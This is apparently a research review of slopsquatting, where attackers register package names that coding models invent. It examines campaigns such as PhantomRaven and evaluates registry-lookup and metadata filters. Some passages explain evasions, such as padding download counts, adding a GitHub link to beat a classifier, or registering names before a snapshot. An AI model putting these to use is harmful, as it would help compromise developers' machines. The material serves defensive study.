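Lanyado and Eriksen showed that people or programs will install a package whose name a model has been recommending, but not how often this happens. Both chose a name because it was already turning up repeatedly, so a typical invented name probably attracts much less interest. Nobody knows how many times models recommended huggingface-cli, or how many users checked first and found the right command.

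Counting the failed lookups in registries' server logs would show which missing packages people and programs are trying to install. When an installer asks for a package that doesn't exist, the registry's server returns a 404 error, and its log can record the name.

The word "slopsquatting" dates from April 2025, when Andrew Nesbitt, who created the package index Ecosyste.ms, and Seth Larson, the security developer-in-residence at the Python Software Foundation, were discussing how these logs of failed lookups could be used to find the invented names most worth registering. Nesbitt said the practice of registering such names needed a name of its own, and Larson suggested combining "slop", a rude word for AI output, with "squatting", as in typosquatting. Nesbitt posted the word on the social network Mastodon. Gooding (2025), writing for the security company Socket on 8 April, credited Larson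 with coining the term and Nesbitt with popularizing it.

The logs alone wouldn't show which failed lookups models caused, because they don't record where a name came from. It might be a typing error, or the name of a company's private package that a badly configured installer looked for in a public registry. Researchers also add lookups. Churilov sent 14,821 requests to check names in November 2026, and any filter that tests whether a package exists sends similar requests on a smaller scale. Comparing the logs with lists of names that models are known to invent would help identify the lookups they caused, though some of those names are also natural human mistakes. Larson told The Register in *LLMs can’t stop making up software dependencies and sabotaging everything* (2025) that it is difficult, and probably impossible, to count the attempted installs that models cause without more transparency.

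Publishing the logs would give attackers a list of the most requested missing names, so they could choose which packages to create without querying any models. A registry could use the same list privately to reserve or block names.

### Have attackers used invented names?

The strongest candidate for a malicious package registered under an invented name is the npm package unused-imports, which was certainly harmful. OSV's *Malicious code in unused-imports (npm)* (2025), published on 27 October, reports that version 9.9.0 fetched a second package from an outside server. That package ran during installation and targeted access tokens for npm, git and automated build systems. The entry does not mention AI.

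Koi Security (2025) made the connection between unused-imports and AI. It found the package among 126 malicious packages with more than 86,000 downloads in total, and named the campaign PhantomRaven. The real package is eslint-plugin-unused-imports, an add-on for ESLint, a program that checks JavaScript code. Koi argued that an AI assistant might suggest the shorter name and that the attacker had chosen names to exploit such mistakes. It also wrote that some victims had installed the packages on an AI's recommendation. But it reported no test in which a model suggested any of the names, and no evidence of what the victims had asked the AI or what it had told them.

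A simpler explanation for the name is that ESLint lets users leave out the prefix in its configuration files, where the add-on appears as just unused-imports. Anyone who copies that name into an install command gets the wrong package. A model could make the same mistake, much as GPT-4o did with pywt, so we can't tell from the name whether the attacker was counting on models or on people.

In *The Return of PhantomRaven*, Misal and Raj (2026) of Endor Labs traced 88 more packages to the same operator. Many had the name of a real package without its prefix. For example, transform-typescript imitated an add-on for Babel, a tool that converts newer JavaScript into older forms. They also call the campaign slopsquatting, but they describe one group of names as a bet that developers will leave out the prefix, a mistake they can make without AI.

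Other names in the campaign suggest an older trick called dependency confusion. The attacker publishes a package under the name of a company's private one, usually with a very high version number, and some installers then download the public copy instead. Koi's list includes pensions-portals-fe and zeus-me-ops-tool, which look like internal company names, and Misal and Raj identify two of the later packages as imitations of private ones at the company Storylane. Sonatype's *PhantomRaven* mentions a package from the campaign with the version number 99.0.0. The operator seems to have tried any unclaimed name that somebody might install, perhaps including some that models invent.

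The operator's intentions are also in dispute. In March 2026 the operator told Endor Labs that there was no malicious intent, and that the data was meant to show organizations they were vulnerable, as evidence for disclosures or claims for bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report security flaws). Misal and Raj found no sign that the code had sent out actual passwords or tokens, which conflicts with the accounts from OSV and Koi. They still had good reasons to classify the packages as malware, because the code collected far more than a demonstration needed, the operator could change it at any time, and users had no notice that they were part of an experiment.

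OpenSourceMalware, a group that tracks harmful packages, attributes between 25% and 41% of the malicious packages that entered the OSV database from October 2024 to January 2025 to bug-bounty researchers. A malware record therefore doesn't establish that a criminal published the package, or why the publisher chose its name.

In *What is Slopsquatting?*, Durnas, who also writes for Aikido, reports that unused-imports had 233 downloads a week in early February 2026. These downloads don't show that models are still recommending the package. Some may come from AI recommendations, but others may come from outdated documentation or from projects that already depend on the package and keep reinstalling it. Durnas suspects slopsquatting but acknowledges that nobody can prove what the attackers intended.

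The evidence is weaker still for a much larger npm campaign in August 2026. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* describes packages such as checkout-mobile-bnpl, which downloaded malware as soon as a program imported them. Despite the headline, the article says only that the names appear to be slopsquatted or randomly generated, and it gives no example of a model recommending one. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) counted 846 packages and found that the campaign generated its npm accounts automatically. According to Compare the Cloud's *Sonatype Identifies 846-Package npm Campaign Using Automated Account Creation*, the campaign also generated its package names automatically, by recombining pieces of legitimate ones. Attackers can produce hundreds of names this way without relying on a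 model to invent them.

### How many invented names get registered

In April 2026, Churilov ran Spracklen's prompts on five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named did not exist, and these made up 2,282 distinct names. By 7 November, somebody had registered 25 of them, or about 1%.

One of the 25 had contained malware, which npm removed. Two others were empty, and the publisher of one said it was there to reserve the name. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of the other 22, so they may include attacks, defensive registrations and ordinary new projects that happen to use the name.

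The list of 104 names that all five models had invented accidentally became public on 30 April, a day after Churilov sent it privately to PyPI's security team and to Socket, and it stayed public for six months. If attackers were watching for such lists, they should have registered these names more often than the others. Somebody registered 1 of the 104 names, compared with 24 of the 2,178 others, about 1% in both groups. But this comparison could only have detected a very large rise, from 1% to about 10%, and people had downloaded the archived copy of the list only 20 times.

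The 1% figure also lacks a comparison with equally plausible names that no model invented. People register new packages all the time, and some would match a model's inventions by chance. Of the 104 shared names, 54 are one edit away from a registered package, so ordinary typosquatters might register them even if no model recommended them.

Attackers can't claim every invented name. PyPI's security team told Churilov that its rules left 41 of the more than 100 PyPI names on an earlier version of the list open to registration. Socket judged that outsiders could register 12 of the 18 npm names. Attackers have even fewer openings in Go and Microsoft's .NET. In Lanyado's test, they could have exploited only 2.9% of the Go answers with invented packages and 21.2% of the .NET ones, according to the DeepLearning.AI item. Many of the Go addresses belonged to a real user's account or an existing web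 domain, and the .NET registry reserves prefixes such as Microsoft and Google for their owners. The invented Go addresses in *Secure or Suspect?* therefore seem less dangerous than their number suggests.

Churilov also found at least 23 names that the models recommended and that had previously hosted malware, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI. The registries had removed the malware before the models ran. This doesn't show that attackers got the names from a model, since typosquatting could have produced the same packages. Some of the packages may also have been online while the models' developers were collecting training data, so the models could have learned the names from the malware.

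## Registry studies: what looking a name up can and cannot establish

The obvious defence against an invented package name is to look it up in the registry before anyone installs it. A lookup shows only whether the registry has a project with that name at that moment, which is less informative than it sounds. Studies of the registries, some older than today's language models, show that working code contains many names the registry doesn't have, and that many names in the registry lead to a project the programmer didn't want.

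### The steps of a lookup

A filter that checks a finished Python answer has to do roughly the following:

1. Extract the names from install commands and import statements. From a line such as `import X.Y`, a simple tool keeps just X.
2. Normalise the install names, so that different spellings of the same name match.
3. Set aside modules that come with Python and files from the user's own project, since neither needs installing.
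4. Translate the remaining import names into install names.
5. Query the registry, either live or through a saved list of its names.
6. Read the result. A request that timed out, for example, doesn't show that a name is missing.

Spracklen and colleagues avoided the third and fourth steps by asking the models for package names, because they saw no way to work out for certain which packages a piece of code needs. A filter often can't do the same because it has only the code.

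Normalising a name is the easy part of looking it up. The rule in the Python Packaging User Guide's *Names and normalization* is to put the name in lower case and replace every run of hyphens, underscores and full stops with a single hyphen. Flask_Heroku and flask.heroku both become flask-heroku, while flaskheroku remains a different name. A tool that skips this step can miss a package that exists. deps.dev's *What's in a name?* gives the example of Pygments, a popular package for colouring source code. A search for "Pygments" in the site's public dataset finds nothing, because the dataset stores the name as "pygments". AWS's *Python package name normalization* describes a similar problem in CodeArtifact, Amazon's service for hosting packages. pip can fetch pigeon_cli from CodeArtifact under that spelling, but the service's own commands recognise only pigeon-cli.

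A filter should preserve capitals in import names, because Python distinguishes them. The old package pycrypto provides a module called Crypto, and a different package provides one called crypto. A filter that lowercases both can't tell which package the code needs.

Keeping only the first part of an import can also lose information. The package `zope.interface` is installed under that full name, and `zope` alone doesn't identify it because several packages put their modules in the `zope` namespace.

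Finding a name in a registry does not establish that the package can be installed. *DockerizeMe* (Horton and Parnin, 2019) describes a tool that works out which packages a Python script needs. One of the paper's examples imports PIL. PyPI had a project named PIL, but it offered no version that pip could install, and the right package was Pillow. A filter that checked only whether the name existed would have approved an install that was bound to fail.

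### Good names that a lookup rejects

Djire and colleagues measured how leaving Python's standard library out of a check affects the hallucination rate. Under default settings, the eight small models they tested produced 79,965 Python names. Checked against PyPI alone, 32.3% of these counted as hallucinations. Adding Python's own modules to the list lowered the figure to 24.7%, so about 6,000 of the roughly 26,000 names first flagged were standard-library modules.

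The table shows the same comparison for three of the defences they tested. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the share of flagged names that were really standard-library modules.

| Method | Hallucination rate with the standard library on the list | Rate without it | Share of flags that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 24.7% | 32.3% | 24% |
| Always taking the most probable token | 19.3% | 27.4% | 30% |
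| Self-refinement | 19.0% | 28.4% | 33% |
| Retrieval | 11.5% | 14.3% | 20% |

The error varies too much for a fixed correction. Under self-refinement, the models gave half as many names and a larger share of them were standard-library modules, so the overestimate grew to 9.4 points. Under retrieval, the prompt already contained the names of registry packages, and the overestimate was 2.8 points. In Ruby, it never exceeded 2.5 points.

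Djire and colleagues warn that leaving the standard library off the list can also change which defence looks best. In their Python results, self-refinement beats always taking the most probable token when the list includes the standard library, and does worse when it doesn't. But the gaps are only 0.3 and 1.0 points, and the self-refinement rate varied by more than a point between runs, so neither ranking is reliable. The false flags would matter more in a filter, which might delete a correct `import math` from a working program.

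The standard library changes between Python versions (tomllib, for example, arrived in 3.11), so the list has to match the version the user runs. Horton and Parnin dealt with this by looking for each module in a clean copy of Python and treating it as standard if Python found it outside the folders for add-on packages.

The filter should also check for standard-library modules before it translates import names into package names. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ModuleGuard*, took 199 standard-library module names from Python's documentation and found that packages on PyPI reuse 182 of them. One package, python-hgijson, contains a module called json, so a filter that translated names first might wrongly map `import json` to that package.

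The names that remain after this step can still be valid. In *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?*, Latendresse, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025) gave 112 Python questions from Stack Overflow to six models from 2024, including GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek V3. They collected 87 distinct names from the import statements, of which 36 belonged to the standard library and 47 were on PyPI. The other four were cv2, dateutil, yaml and client.

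All four names are real. The first three are the import names of opencv-python, python-dateutil and PyYAML. The last came from an answer by Llama 3.1 and refers to a module inside a library called emailage. A filter that only looked up import names would have raised four false alarms.

Users still had a problem, because the three mismatched names appeared 24 times across the models' answers and only five of those answers included an install command. Anyone who didn't already know that yaml comes from PyYAML would have had to find out. A filter that supplied the right install command would help them, but one that rejected the name would make things worse.

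The table that matches import names to install names has to be large. Horton and Parnin built theirs mainly by installing the 10,000 leading packages on PyPI, about 6% of the registry at the time, and recording which modules each one provided. They tested their tool, DockerizeMe, on 2,891 scripts that still had import errors after an earlier tool had tried installing a package with the same name as each import. DockerizeMe cleared the import errors in 892 of them, or 31%. Of 30 remaining failures that they examined, half came from an import that the tool couldn't match to a package.

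Zhu and colleagues wrote a program that works out which modules a package would install by reading its configuration files, without running its code. Its results matched a real installation for about 96% of the packages they tested. It can process about four million package versions in ten hours, so it is now practical to cover the whole registry.

Package authors could also declare their import names. *PEP 794* (Cannon, 2025) proposed an optional metadata field for this, and Python's packaging community accepted it in September 2025. jcgoran (2025) points out that at least six build tools would need to support the field. If it is missing, the proposal allows tools to assume that the import name matches the install name, which is true of most projects. That may be a poor guess for the code people run, since Horton and Parnin's earlier work found a package with the same name as an import only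 about 45% of the time.

### Wrong names that pass

Latendresse and colleagues also found three names that passed the PyPI lookup but weren't the right packages to install. The sklearn entry is a deprecated project, and the package people want is scikit-learn. The imblearn page directs visitors to imbalanced-learn instead. The models wrote myapp as a placeholder for the user's own program, but PyPI has a test package with that name.

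In a second test with newer questions, a model used some_module as a placeholder in the same way as myapp. The lookup flagged some_module because nobody had registered it, and passed myapp only because a stranger had once uploaded a package with that name.

Vaidya and colleagues looked for a more dangerous version of this problem, which they call import-squatting. When a popular package's import name differs from its install name, an attacker can register the import name as a separate package. The team unpacked the packages on PyPI around the start of 2019 and found about 3,500 candidates. For example, requirements-parser provides a module called requirements, and an unrelated package has the install name requirements.

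The researchers examined 50 of the candidates by hand and found no sign of an attack. If those 50 were a fair sample, the true share of attacks could still have been as high as 6%, or around 200 packages. PyPI has also grown more than sixfold since then. Even a harmless namesake is the wrong package. If a user needs requirements-parser but installs requirements, the installation will succeed, but the program won't work.

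Some import names match more than one package. Both PyJWT and a package called jwt provide a module named jwt, and both python-slugify and awesome-slugify provide slugify. Four variants of OpenCV provide cv2, and according to their documentation, users should install only one. Zhu and colleagues found that 21% of the packages on PyPI shared at least one module path with another package. That figure overstates the difficulty for a filter, because many of the overlaps are leftover folders of tests and examples that nobody means to import.

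According to Zhu and colleagues, earlier tools either assumed that each module belonged to one package or picked the most popular candidate. Picking the most popular candidate is a sensible default for a filter, although it will sometimes be wrong for code that uses a less common package. It also makes the translation table harder to abuse. If the table treated all packages alike, an attacker could upload a package containing a module called yaml, and the table would list it as an equal match with PyYAML. Cannon warns that the new metadata field could contain false claims too, and suggests scrutinizing any obscure project that declares the same import name as a very popular one.

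### Once somebody registers the name

A lookup on npm would have flagged react-codeshift until Eriksen registered it, and approved it from then on. Being in a registry is no evidence that a package is safe, and Spracklen and colleagues call such filters ineffective as a defence for this reason.

How much this matters depends on whether the filter is meant to spare users from failed installs or to keep harmful code off their machines.

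The objection matters little for failed installs. More than six months after Churilov collected names that five models had invented, people had registered only about 1% of them, so a lookup would still have caught the other 99%.

For harmful installs, the objection is close to decisive. A name can't do any damage until an attacker registers it, and from then on it passes the lookup. The 1% that gets through includes every name that an attacker has chosen to register, so it isn't a random sample.

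Calling registry lookups "ineffective" slightly overstates the problem, because people keep the names that models give them. A lookup on the day the model wrote the instruction to run react-codeshift would have caught the mistake before it spread to other repositories. A filter could also record the names it rejects and flag any that are later registered. This works only if the filter checks a name before an attacker registers it, and an attacker who queries the models systematically may well register it first.

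### What a filter can add to the lookup

To stop harmful installs, a filter needs a reason to trust a name beyond finding it in the registry. Several rules could provide one, but all of them also reject some good packages, especially new or little-used ones.

An allow-list filter accepts only approved packages, so an attacker gains nothing by registering a new name. Spracklen and colleagues accept that a curated list would work better than the full registry, but call it "blunt and reactive" because someone must constantly check and update it.

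For ordinary questions, a list of well-known packages may leave out few relevant libraries. The third-party libraries in the study by Latendresse and colleagues had a median of almost 7,000 stars on GitHub, where users mark projects they like, and a median age of nearly eight years, so such a list would probably include most of them. But these medians don't describe the least-known libraries, which a list would leave out. Horton and Parnin's table of 10,000 leading packages had many gaps when they tried it on difficult scripts.

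An approved package can also become malicious. In 2018 an attacker offered to help maintain event-stream, a popular but neglected npm package, and used the access to add code that stole cryptocurrency. According to Vaidya and colleagues, nobody noticed for 46 days.

**Popularity thresholds.** A program can enforce a minimum download count without human review, but the right minimum depends on the registry. In the data Vaidya and colleagues collected, a threshold of 1,000 downloads would have excluded about 10% of PyPI packages and 80% of npm packages.

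Attackers can inflate a package's download count by downloading it repeatedly. They may not need to if models often recommend the name. Lanyado's empty huggingface-cli package would have easily passed this download threshold.

Download numbers can also be awkward to get. In *Pre-PEP*, the forum discussion that preceded Cannon's proposal, one participant argued that programming tools should suggest only very popular packages. Another asked where the tools would get the numbers, since PyPI's download data is in a Google database that requires an account and credit card details.

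Vaidya and colleagues suggest a milder measure, an "obscurity alert". When someone requests a little-used package whose name resembles a popular one, the installer would show them the popular name and have them confirm their choice. This harms niche packages much less, because users can still install them. However, it works better against human typing errors than against names invented by models, most of which don't closely resemble any real name. An alert for every obscure package would catch more invented names, but people who use niche packages would see it constantly and might stop reading it.

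Similar names are also usually harmless. Vaidya and colleagues examined 100 pairs of npm packages whose long names differed by one character. They judged 89 pairs harmless, nine suspicious and one malicious, and couldn't decide about the last.

A filter can set an age threshold and reject any package registered in, say, the past 90 days. Some installers can also enforce a waiting period. PyPI had about 573,000 packages in the count that Spracklen and colleagues used, and about 857,000 in July 2026. It gained around 300 packages a day between the two counts, so a 90-day rule would block roughly 28,000 packages at any time.

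The delay helps only if somebody discovers the harmful packages before the delay ends. Vaidya and colleagues describe two campaigns that used lookalike names. Discovery took 12 days on npm and 99 days on PyPI, so a 90-day rule would have stopped the npm packages but let the PyPI ones through for the nine days before they were discovered. A patient attacker could also register a name and leave the package empty until it was old enough.

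When Vaidya and colleagues checked, 57% of PyPI packages and about 61% of npm packages had gone a year without a release. Some were abandoned, and others were small packages that were finished. A filter that also required a recent release, as a sign of maintenance, would reject both.

The filter can check names against a saved copy of the registry's package list and ignore everything registered later. If the copy dates from the end of the model's training data, nobody could have added a package to it by studying that model's mistakes.

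A snapshot goes out of date quickly. One taken in January 2024 would have lacked about a third of the names on PyPI by July 2026. The missing names matter mainly when the user asks for a new package by name or the model can search the web, since a model working from memory can't have learned about packages that didn't exist during its training.

A snapshot also includes any invented names that someone had registered before it was taken. Lanyado's huggingface-cli, for example, was presumably on the January 2024 list that Spracklen and colleagues used. If a new model repeats names that an older one invented, attackers may have had years to register them before the snapshot.

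A company can run its own package index, with a service such as CodeArtifact, and set its installers to use only that index. The restriction then covers every installation, whereas a filter on a model's answers would miss package names that came from a colleague or an old set of instructions.

The protection depends on how packages get into the index. An index that copies any PyPI package on request will also copy the attacker's. If staff have to approve each package, the index is an allow-list with the same drawbacks, and a developer who needs something published last week must wait for approval. The company also has to stop its installers from falling back on the public registry when a name is missing, or they will look for invented names on PyPI.

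## Trials of filters applied to finished answers

Many people have proposed filters for package names, but few have tested one with a model. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested one on 300 prompts. The filter looks up each name on PyPI, checks the metadata of registered packages, and makes the model try again when a name fails. The filter eventually accepted code for 76% of the prompts. However, many of the names it rejected were probably correct, and the trial had no independent check for names wrongly accepted or rejected.

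### A pipeline with retries and a second model

The main model was Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough for many people to run on their own machines. The prompts were one-line requests for Python code, which Raj and Sahu wrote by hand. About 140 were ordinary tasks, 55 needed obscure libraries, and 105 tried to provoke an invented name, for example by mentioning a package that doesn't exist or by asking for the newest and most capable library for some job. The pipeline works as follows:

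1. An extractor collects names from import statements and `pip install` commands, looking only inside blocks of code.
2. The filter looks up each name on PyPI.
3. If PyPI has no such name, the filter consults a table of 24 import names and their install names. For cv2 it finds opencv-python and checks that instead. A missing name that isn't in the table counts as hallucinated.
4. If PyPI has the name, a classifier judges whether the package looks genuine. Install names from the table have to pass this test too.
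5. If any name fails, the model answers the prompt again at a higher temperature.
6. If the second answer also fails, a bigger model, Llama 3.3 70B, takes over and gets two attempts of its own.

For security reasons, the filter consults the table only after a failed lookup. If an attacker registered cv2 on PyPI, a filter that translated names first would turn cv2 into opencv-python, find a reputable package and approve the answer. The user might then type `pip install cv2` and get the attacker's code. Under Raj and Sahu's rule, the lookup finds the attacker's cv2, so the filter skips the table and the classifier judges the package by its own metadata. The filter can use the table to approve only names that nobody has registered, which can't harm anyone at that moment.

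This rule can fail when a correct import name is also the name of another project on PyPI. For example, Pillow is imported as PIL, but the lookup for pil finds an old project with that name. The filter therefore never reaches the table entry for Pillow, and the classifier rejects the old project.

Churilov avoids this problem by tracking where each name appears. If a name appears only in import statements, Churilov translates it to a package name and accepts the code if that package exists. If the name appears even once in an install command, Churilov leaves it unchanged, because pip will fetch exactly that name. A filter could follow the same rule and print the right install command beside the code. It would then accept PIL in an import and still catch the attacker's cv2 in an install command.

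### What counted as clean

Of the 300 first answers, 186 passed the filter. A retry fixed 28 of the other 114. The remaining 86 prompts went to the bigger model, which attempted 85 (a rate limit stopped the last one) and gave an acceptable answer to 14. In total, 228 prompts ended with an acceptable answer. For the other 72, the user would have seen a warning not to install the packages.

"Clean" means only that an answer passed Raj and Sahu's filter. The measure doesn't depend on whether the code runs or whether the packages suit the task. If an attacker had registered an invented package name and added a link to GitHub, an answer recommending that package could well have counted as clean.

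The 76% also depends on the mix of prompts, more than a third of which were traps. The main model used up both attempts on 73% of one group of traps, but on only 5% of the security and system administration tasks and none of the data engineering tasks. People who ask ordinary questions would therefore see far fewer warnings.

Raj and Sahu also report a large improvement during development. In an early version, the main model used up its attempts on 79% of the prompts (55 of 70). That figure fell to 57% (33 of 58) after they fixed the extractor, 30% (18 of 60) after they added the table, and 28.7% in the full run. The model was the same throughout, and the main change was in how often the filter raised a false alarm, yet they call the 79% "unmitigated" in their conclusion, as if it were the model's own error rate.

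The early extractor searched the whole answer, including the prose, and took words such as "github" and "python" for package names. It also picked up "as" and "np" from `import numpy as np`. One of the 24 students who tried the tool typed a request to install "requests, flask and pandas" and found that the filter treated "and" as a hallucinated package. (21 of the 24 said they would use the tool, but they were fellow students of one of its authors.)

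The drop from 57% to 30% has more than one possible cause. When Raj and Sahu added the table, they also switched to the version of scikit-learn (a machine-learning library) that matched their saved classifiers. A mismatch can change a classifier's output. The sets of prompts also overlapped only partly. The table did help by excusing 29 names in the full run, though these involved only four of its 24 entries.

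If the prompts were roughly comparable, more than half of the early version's failures were false alarms. Raj and Sahu reasonably conclude that cleaning up the extracted names mattered more than the choice of classifier. Earlier versions of Churilov's study needed similar corrections. They counted 1,394 hallucinated mentions for Claude Haiku 4.5, but 189 of these were correct import names. Together, the corrections lowered every model's hallucination rate by about a fifth. Churilov's translation table covers about 1,157 import names, nearly fifty times as many as Raj and Sahu's, but still lacks some rare ones.

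### Why retries and the bigger model fixed so little

The retry fixed 25% of the rejected answers, and the bigger model fixed 16% of those it received. False alarms probably explain part of why these rates are low. If a task involves images, the main model may import PIL in its first answer and again on the retry, and the bigger model may import it too. The filter then rejects all of these answers, even though they are good.

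Raj and Sahu explain the bigger model's poor results differently. Both models belong to the Llama family, had similar training, and often gave the same invented names. They therefore recommend a fallback from another family, such as Qwen, although they lacked the budget to try one. Their evidence is thin. Of the eight names they list as appearing in both models' answers, at least three (pdfgenius, ultrarag and hyperfaiss) are names they had put into prompts as bait. Unrelated models can also repeat a name from the question.

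Choosing a model from another company may not help much either. Churilov compared the names that five models had invented and found the largest overlap between DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini. Of the 1,005 names that at least one of these two invented, both invented 344, or 34%. The overlap was only 18% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which come from the same company. Measuring the overlap is therefore a better way to choose a fallback model than going by which company made it.

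Raj and Sahu raise the temperature on retries to get a different answer, but they don't compare this with asking again at the same temperature or with telling the model which name failed. Spracklen's team found that models invented more names at higher temperatures, so raising the temperature may have led to more invented names in the retries.

Surprisingly, the main model used the requested name only once in ten prompts that asked for a specific nonexistent package. In six cases it chose a real alternative, such as pdfplumber instead of pdfgenius. In the other three it changed the name, giving fastvector for fastvectorai, fastyaml for fastyamlparser and faiss for hyperfaiss. The filter rejected faiss, but that is the import name of a well-known search library, so this answer was probably fine too. Djire's team had found that small models mostly go along with an invented name. Ten prompts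 are too few to overturn that finding, but they suggest that the behavior depends on the model and the wording.

### The registered half of the rejected names

Over the 385 runs by the two models, the filter judged 823 names and rejected 179, including 90 that were on PyPI. Raj and Sahu conclude that about half of what small local models hallucinate is already on PyPI as squatted names or poor imitations, which a lookup alone would miss.

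The names themselves suggest that the classifier was often wrong:

| Registered name | Times rejected | Package that provides the import |
|---|---|---|
| pil | 36 | Pillow |
| faiss | 10 | faiss-cpu or faiss-gpu |
| tabula | 4 | tabula-py |
| haystack | 2 | haystack-ai |
| camelot | 1 | camelot-py |
| skimage | 1 | scikit-image |
| 30 other names | 36 | unclear |

Six names account for 54 of the 90 rejections, and each is the correct way to import a real library. Some may have come from install commands, where they would be mistakes, but the published counts don't separate imports from install commands. Without these six, 36 of the remaining 125 rejected names, or 29%, were registered. That figure assumes the classifier was right about all 36. Raj and Sahu acknowledge that they haven't audited every name and that some may be legitimate niche projects. One of them, taskgraph, is the name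 of a Mozilla project.

The unregistered half contains false alarms too. It includes pkg-resources, the setuptools module, which a program can import quite correctly.

Churilov started with names that were unregistered when the models suggested them, and found that people had registered about 1% within six months. Raj and Sahu counted every registered name that their classifier rejected, regardless of when or why somebody had registered it. These results therefore don't show that attackers have claimed half of the names that models invent.

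Under Raj and Sahu's rule, the table could not have excused any of the 90 registered names, yet they also count this as a security success. Most of the 90 should have been excused.

### Telling good packages from bad by their metadata

Raj and Sahu judged registered packages with a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees (here 400). Eight of its ten features come from the package's name, such as its length, its similarity to popular names and whether it contains words like "super" or "magic". The other two are the number of maintainers and whether the project links to GitHub.

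These two metadata features provide 82% of the classifier's signal, so Raj and Sahu tried replacing the forest with a rule that accepts a package if it has a listed maintainer or a GitHub link. The rule averaged an F1 score of 0.99 and the forest 0.98. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flags that are right with the share of bad names caught.

These near-perfect scores don't show that the rule can tell a good registered package from a bad one. Raj and Sahu first tested the classifiers largely on names that also appeared in the training data. They noticed this and repeated the test with separate names, but the new test sets contained only 2 to 12 bad names for each model. Any bad name missing from PyPI would also have had no maintainers and no link, so the rule would have caught it for the same reason a lookup would.

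The rule is weaker still in live use. Raj and Sahu say the maintainer count they get from PyPI is basically zero for most projects, because PyPI's interface shows maintainers only to administrators. With a count of zero, the rule rejects every package without a GitHub link, including sound projects that keep their code elsewhere, and an attacker can get around this by adding a link.

It may be possible to fill in the missing counts. The *PyPI Objects Reference* for pypiwrap, a program for reading PyPI's data, describes an "ownership" field that lists a project's owners and maintainers. The documentation of pypi-json, a similar program, has the same field. But an attacker needs an account to publish a package, so the attacker's project will normally have an owner too. The owners' identities and other publications would be more informative than their number.

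### Probabilities instead of verdicts

Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, give each suspicious name a probability of being bad, so that a company can decide for itself what to block and what to send to a person for review. Their detector extracts the imports, sets aside the standard library, translates 15 common import names and looks up the rest on PyPI. It then assigns these starting probabilities:

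| What the detector finds | Probability that the name is bad |
|---|---|
| not on PyPI | 98% |
| not on PyPI, but one edit away from a name that is | 99% |
| PyPI didn't answer | 50% |
| registered in the past 180 days, with a single release | 40% |
| registered in the past 180 days, with no author given | 30% |
| registered in the past 180 days, with a summary of one word or none | 25% |

If several findings apply to a registered package, the detector uses the highest of their probabilities. It doesn't multiply them, because the metadata findings all depend on the package being new and so aren't independent.

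Reviewers' decisions can change these numbers. Each probability is the average of a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, $a$ and $b$. One can think of them as $a$ bad packages and $b$ good ones that the detector has already seen. After reviewers confirm $s$ bad packages and clear $f$ good ones, the probability becomes

$$\frac{a+s}{a+b+s+f}$$

The rule about missing authors starts with $a=3$ and $b=7$, which gives a probability of 30%. If reviewers clear the next 20 packages it flags, the probability falls to 3/30, or 10%. The rule about missing names starts with $a=98$ and $b=2$, so 20 false alarms would lower its probability only to 98/120, or 82%. Hillah and colleagues chose the metadata values by engineering judgement and deliberately gave them little weight, so that real cases would soon outweigh them.

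The team ran the detector on 1,734 programs written by six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and CodeLlama 7B. Of these, 1,134 were answers to realistic tasks from BigCodeBench, a standard test that uses many libraries. The other 600 were answers to prompts about niche or invented libraries, and many of these prompts named the library.

No program for the realistic tasks imported a package missing from PyPI, though without the translation table the detector would have raised 24 false alarms about cv2 and dateutil. All 244 programs with missing packages came from the niche prompts. BigCodeBench tasks mostly involve mainstream libraries that models know well, so finding no missing packages there doesn't show that current models have stopped inventing them. Churilov found invented names in 2.75% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to a wider set of questions.

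With the lookup alone, 95.6% of the detector's flags were right, and it caught 88.1% of the bad programs. These percentages imply about 10 false alarms and 29 misses, which are hard to explain because Hillah and colleagues also used a PyPI lookup with the same translation table to decide which programs were bad. They describe the detector's rule and this standard as identical by definition, so there should have been no errors.

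Adding the metadata rules produced ten more flags, all for two packages, pyzenith and chartcraft. Both are on PyPI, so the scoring counted all ten flags as errors, and the share of correct flags fell to 91.5%. A metadata flag can never count as correct under this scoring, and Hillah and colleagues don't judge whether either package is bad, so the trial can't show whether the metadata rules are useful. Pyzenith, at least, doesn't look like an abandoned decoy, since it had 18 releases by then.

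The team also reports that the detector's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that they match how often the flags are right. The average gap over all 235 flags was 2.9 percentage points, but 225 of those flags came from the lookup and dominate the average. The detector gave the ten metadata flags a probability of 30%, and none of them were right. Hillah and colleagues intend such flags to prompt human review. A company that blocked everything above 50% would let both packages through.

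### A metadata check built for deceptive names

A fairer test of metadata needs registered packages that people have already sorted into harmful and harmless. *ConfuGuard* (Jiang, Çakar and colleagues, 2025) provides such a test. The system it describes searches six registries, including PyPI and npm, for packages whose names imitate popular ones. A security company uses it to scan new packages, not to filter models' answers, but it has to make the same decision about a registered name as such a filter would.

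ConfuGuard treats packages with more than 5,000 weekly downloads on PyPI, npm or RubyGems as likely targets. It compares other names with these by edit distance and by embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place related names close together. It then reads the metadata of each suspicious package and applies more than a dozen rules to pick out the harmless ones. For example, a package looks less suspicious if its description shows a different purpose or it shares a maintainer with the popular package. A language model helps apply the rules that require reading a description. The system gives the results different weights and adds them up to get a risk score.

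The table shows how the filter did on a collection of packages from earlier research and on packages from live use. Suspected attacks are packages with deceptive names but no malware so far.

| Packages | Active attacks caught | Suspected attacks caught | Harmless packages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research collection | 386 of 443 (87%) | 80 of 136 (59%) | 72 of 463 (16%) |
| Live use | 41 of 45 (91%) | 110 of 134 (82%) | 532 of 1,023 (52%) |

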